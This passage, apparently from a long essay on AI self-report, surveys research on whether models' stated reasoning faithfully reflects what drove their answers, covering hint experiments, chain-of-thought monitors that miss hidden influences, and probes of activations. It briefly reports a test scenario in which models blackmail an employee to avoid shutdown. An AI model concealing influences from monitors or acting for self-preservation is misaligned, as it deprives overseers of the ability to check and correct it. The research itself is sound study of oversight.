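Here, a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose an adapter's three parts contribute 4, 0 and 3 to decisions. If they contribute 8, 0 and 6 to reports, the similarity is 1, because the proportions are the same. If only the second part contributes to reports, the similarity is 0.

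The average was 0.34 for the models with faithful reports and 0.08 for the others. Reports depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the models with faithful reports, but on layer 49 in the others. Information stored that late may affect a choice without reaching the processes that produce a report.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, the faithful models recovered a given share of their performance on the other task with 8 to 12 times fewer parts. The researchers also restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences, and its reports became markedly more accurate. Forcing the information into earlier layers apparently made it easier to report.

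Guo and colleagues found a similar connection in the hint experiments. They changed each model's activations at many places and measured the effects on its answers and its explanations. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model whose explanations followed its current behaviour, and 0.527 in the model trained with no limit on how much its behaviour could change.

Shared structure can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson's faithful and unfaithful models had overlapping similarity scores, and some faithful models scored low. Those models may have produced correct reports through an unconnected process. All the faithful models in the main comparison came from the later copy, so other effects of longer training may have contributed to the difference. The preferences were simple sums of five features, which makes them much easier to locate than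 information that bears holistically on a belief.

Shared structure does not show privileged access either. A researcher who can examine the same weights might learn the model's preferences just as accurately, and Ferrara's classifier detected changes that the models failed to report. In the table, "privileged access" means an advantage over an outsider who cannot run or inspect the model.

| What the model reports | What the evidence supports | Privileged access? |
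|---|---|---|
| Learned habits, with an adapter | Often correct self-description, with omissions and false alarms | Not shown, because no comparable outsider took part |
| Random preferences learned from choices | Correct self-description in some large models, probably grounded | Not shown by the accuracy of the reports or by shared structure |
| Its answer without a hint, after training | Correct self-description that can follow changes in behaviour | Yes, though self-simulation may explain it |
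| The meaning of its internal features | Correct self-description after training | Disputed, because close relatives do about as well |
| Its knowledge of language | Little advantage beyond similarity between models | No |
| Labels based on its own activations | Success that the input alone can explain | No |
| An injected concept | Occasional correct reports that depend on the activations | Yes, but whether the model recognises its own state is disputed |
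| Meaningless changes to its activations | No useful reports without special training | No |

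## Written-out reasoning as a self-report

In most of these tests, researchers asked a model to describe itself. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, reads like a running self-report, but the model also uses it as notes to work out its answer.

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the total is 408. If someone changes the 68 to 58 before the model adds, it will probably answer 398, so the answer depends partly on the text. A reader can also treat the text as an account of why the model answered 408, which seems accurate here.

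Researchers can test whether a model's written-out reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. But even if every sentence of the reasoning affects the answer, the reasoning may leave out other things that influenced it.

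### Reasoning that passes on a hint

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they found a chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

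They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the beginning of this chain of thought and had the model complete it 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The text therefore passed on the influence of a hint the model could no longer see. This reasoning helped produce the answer but was not a faithful account of it.

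The share of answers that followed the professor's hint usually rose gradually through the reasoning, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues think the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

They found a similar pattern when a model decided whether to interview job candidates. The résumés were identical except for names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. The names affected which kinds of sentences appeared, which helped explain the bias in the decisions. Overqualification may be the model's real reason for rejecting someone, while the name, like Professor Moody's mood, explains why that reason came up.

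A chain of thought can also cite a reason that made little difference. In one test scenario, models blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down, and some write that their survival comes first. When Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning without any such sentence, the decisions hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect. The researchers suggest that the remarks about survival are mostly rationalisations. But the experiment removed only the remarks, so a goal of self-preservation, if the model had one, could still have affected the decision through the activations without appearing in the text.

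### The hint experiments

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test for omissions in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and found that models' answers changed while their reasoning did not mention the cause. Later versions usually have four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different, usually wrong, answer.
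3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the best-known results in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written-out reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

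Young ran the test on 12 openly available models, including some from early 2026. The acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Possible reasons are that Young's hints were more explicit, that his criteria may have been broader, and that the model may have changed in the meantime.

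The rates also depend on the method used to judge the cases. Young had a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge every case. He also used a two-stage method that searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
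| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data label it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor. A keyword search finds any mention of him, even if the text then argues for the answer on other grounds. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him, which is closer to what we want to know.

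Some omissions may not be faults. Changing a prompt can alter a model's reasoning even if the change has no bearing on the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that comparing answers with and without the hint therefore can't show whether it influenced a particular response. When Young moved the target answer to first place, models switched answers in only 186 of 5,976 runs, so chance switches were probably uncommon. But if chance produced that many switches in the top row of the table, it would account for over a quarter of them, and the models would have been right not to cite the hint in those cases.

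In everyday use, the influence is often less conspicuous than a professor's verdict. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added casual details to requests to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. A user choosing a flight might mention that one airline has been criticised for its labour practices. Another model, the monitor, was given the exact detail to look for and then read the chain of thought. In everyday choices like this one, the monitor detected the influence in only 16% of the cases where the detail had changed the decision. When the models chose a software library for a coding task, the monitor detected nearly all such influences. For the Claude models, the monitor could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements of the influence.

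The position of the cue may also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) notes that experimenters usually put the cue in the user's message rather than in the developer's standing instructions. AI companies use monitors that read written-out reasoning to look for misbehaviour, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra.

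### Why the hint is missing

Suppose a model follows the professor's hint but doesn't mention it. The weights may lead from "a professor favours B" to the answer B without any activation representing the professor's opinion as a reason. Or the activations may represent the opinion as a reason, but it doesn't get into the text. Or the model may represent the opinion and be able to mention it, but training has discouraged mentioning it, perhaps by rewarding answers that seem to rest on the subject matter alone.

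Only the direct route through the weights would involve morphological content. Even then, only the background information that makes the hint count as evidence might qualify, for instance that professors are usually right about their own subjects. The hint itself would not, because it is in the prompt.

The explanations make different predictions about what researchers would find inside the model.

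| Why the text omits the hint | What experiments should show |
|---|---|
| The hint acted directly through the weights | No activation represents it as a reason, but editing the weights that embody trust in experts changes the answer |
| The model represented it but did not write it | Some activation represents it as a reason, and changing that activation changes the answer |
| Training discouraged the model from mentioning it | The same, and a copy trained without the discouragement follows the hint as often but mentions it more |

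Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of the hint in the activations of three small models, using only cases in which the text did not mention it. Their probes could identify the option the hint had favoured from the activations at the end of the reasoning, with more than 86% accuracy in two of the models. In one example, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end.

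This shows that information about the hint was still present. But the probes also worked when the model had ignored the hint, so they don't show that the model represented the hint as a reason. Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to distinguish models that had switched to the hinted answer from models that would have given it anyway. These probes did better than a monitor that read the whole text. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a similar probe, which reads the activations at the point where the model states its answer.

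Such a probe might succeed without finding a representation of the reason. A model is more likely to follow a hint when the question is difficult for it, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting difficulty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use help produce the answer. Researchers would have to change those features to find out.

The evidence that training discourages models from mentioning hints is also indirect. Young searched the models' chains of thought and final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of chains of thought contained such words, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that most such answers simply leave the point out. But in one case, gpt-oss-120b wrote in its reasoning that it would not state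 that an option was false, "to avoid confusion".

In these cases, the model had represented the information, because it wrote it in its chain of thought. But it left the information out of its final answer, and answers are usually shorter than the reasoning behind them. The figures don't show what part training played in the omission.

In Young's experiment, models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than any other hint, which we might not expect if training had mainly taught them to hide embarrassing influences. However, the hint's wording also told them to use the information. Duzan and Stickland's results better fit the idea that training discourages models from mentioning influences. When they added an instruction of the kind developers use to keep a model on topic, detection fell from 16% to 5%, though the casual details still swayed the choices. So a model can stop mentioning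 an influence that still affects it. But an instruction in the prompt caused this change, and training may not work the same way.

The models that Guo and colleagues trained to report hints could describe a hint's effect, but the training may have created the representation behind the report, so the result doesn't show that models have one without such training. Macar and colleagues found a gradual effect, as we might expect if hints act directly through the weights, but they did not examine the activations. Bürger and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the mechanism by which models leave such influences out of their written reasoning remains an open question.

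Researchers can also ask a model about its reasoning afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers insert a thought into a model's chain of thought to make it leave an expected item out of a list, then ask why the item is missing. As the title indicates, the models don't report the inserted thought's influence. A model's later explanation can evidently be unfaithful even when the reason is in its own written reasoning.

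### Steps that a model has to write down

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues distinguished tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought from tasks for which it needs one. A model has a fixed number of layers to compute each word, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before writing. On a hard task, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. A reader can see those results, and the model can't leave them out because it needs them. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in the same year that the known failures of faithfulness came from easier tasks, on which the chain of thought could rationalise an answer the model had already reached.

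Duzan and Stickland tested this by making their casual details harder to use. They might write that a second company operated an airline, that a third handled its baggage and that the third had withheld overtime pay, instead of writing that the airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. They confirmed that the models could connect these statements, which were scattered through the prompt, when allowed to reason in writing, but mostly could not otherwise. To make the models depend on written reasoning in this way, the chain needed six links for most models and fifteen for Claude Sonnet and Opus.

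The monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. Korbak is therefore right that necessary reasoning is more informative, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. A model can work through a company's record step by step in its written reasoning and then cite price as the reason for choosing a flight.

Bürger and colleagues found failures on tasks that were hard from the start. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They selected cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time if it had to answer at once, so the text could not be a rationalisation of a diagnosis already made. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model was right. From this they calculated

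minimum influence = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

score = share of correct answers whose reasoning uses the fact / minimum influence

with a maximum score of 1. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. The fact then influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. If only 2% of the texts behind those answers use it in their reasoning, the score is 0.1.

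In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an item headed "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The scores for both were close to zero. The texts often repeated the patient's sex from the record but almost never used it in an argument. The method can't show that a fact had no influence, so a model would get a perfect score if its texts listed every fact as used. This limitation doesn't affect the low scores, but they come only from models with at most 31 billion weights.

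The model may have needed the text for other parts of the diagnosis and added the effect of the patient's sex at the end. To test this, the researchers let the model reason without knowing the sex and stopped it as soon as its answer had settled. They then inserted the sex into the record while keeping the reasoning, and the activations behind it, unchanged. Inserting the sex this late had only about 7% of the effect of including it from the beginning. For the thyroxine item, the figure was 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come from changes to the reasoning, although the reasoning cited neither fact.

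The argument from necessary steps leaves out the background knowledge that makes each step seem right. A model may write that one hormone level is high and another low, and conclude that the thyroid is underactive. This step requires knowledge of what that combination means. The model could write that down too, but this leads to the same regress as memory retrieval, so some of what guides the next step has to stay in the weights.

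Some of that knowledge is evidence about the diagnosis. Many thyroid conditions are more common in women, so the patient's sex changes how likely each diagnosis is before anyone looks at the blood tests. The patient's sex could shift successive steps towards a diagnosis, much as the base rate shifts the verdicts of the clinic's unit, without the model ever representing how common the condition is. That information would then be a good candidate for morphological content, but Bürger and colleagues did not search the activations for it.

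They suggest that a chain of thought will usually reveal a factor if the model has to spend many consecutive words working on it specifically. A complicated plan to cheat on a task might require this, but knowing which patients tend to get a disease does not.
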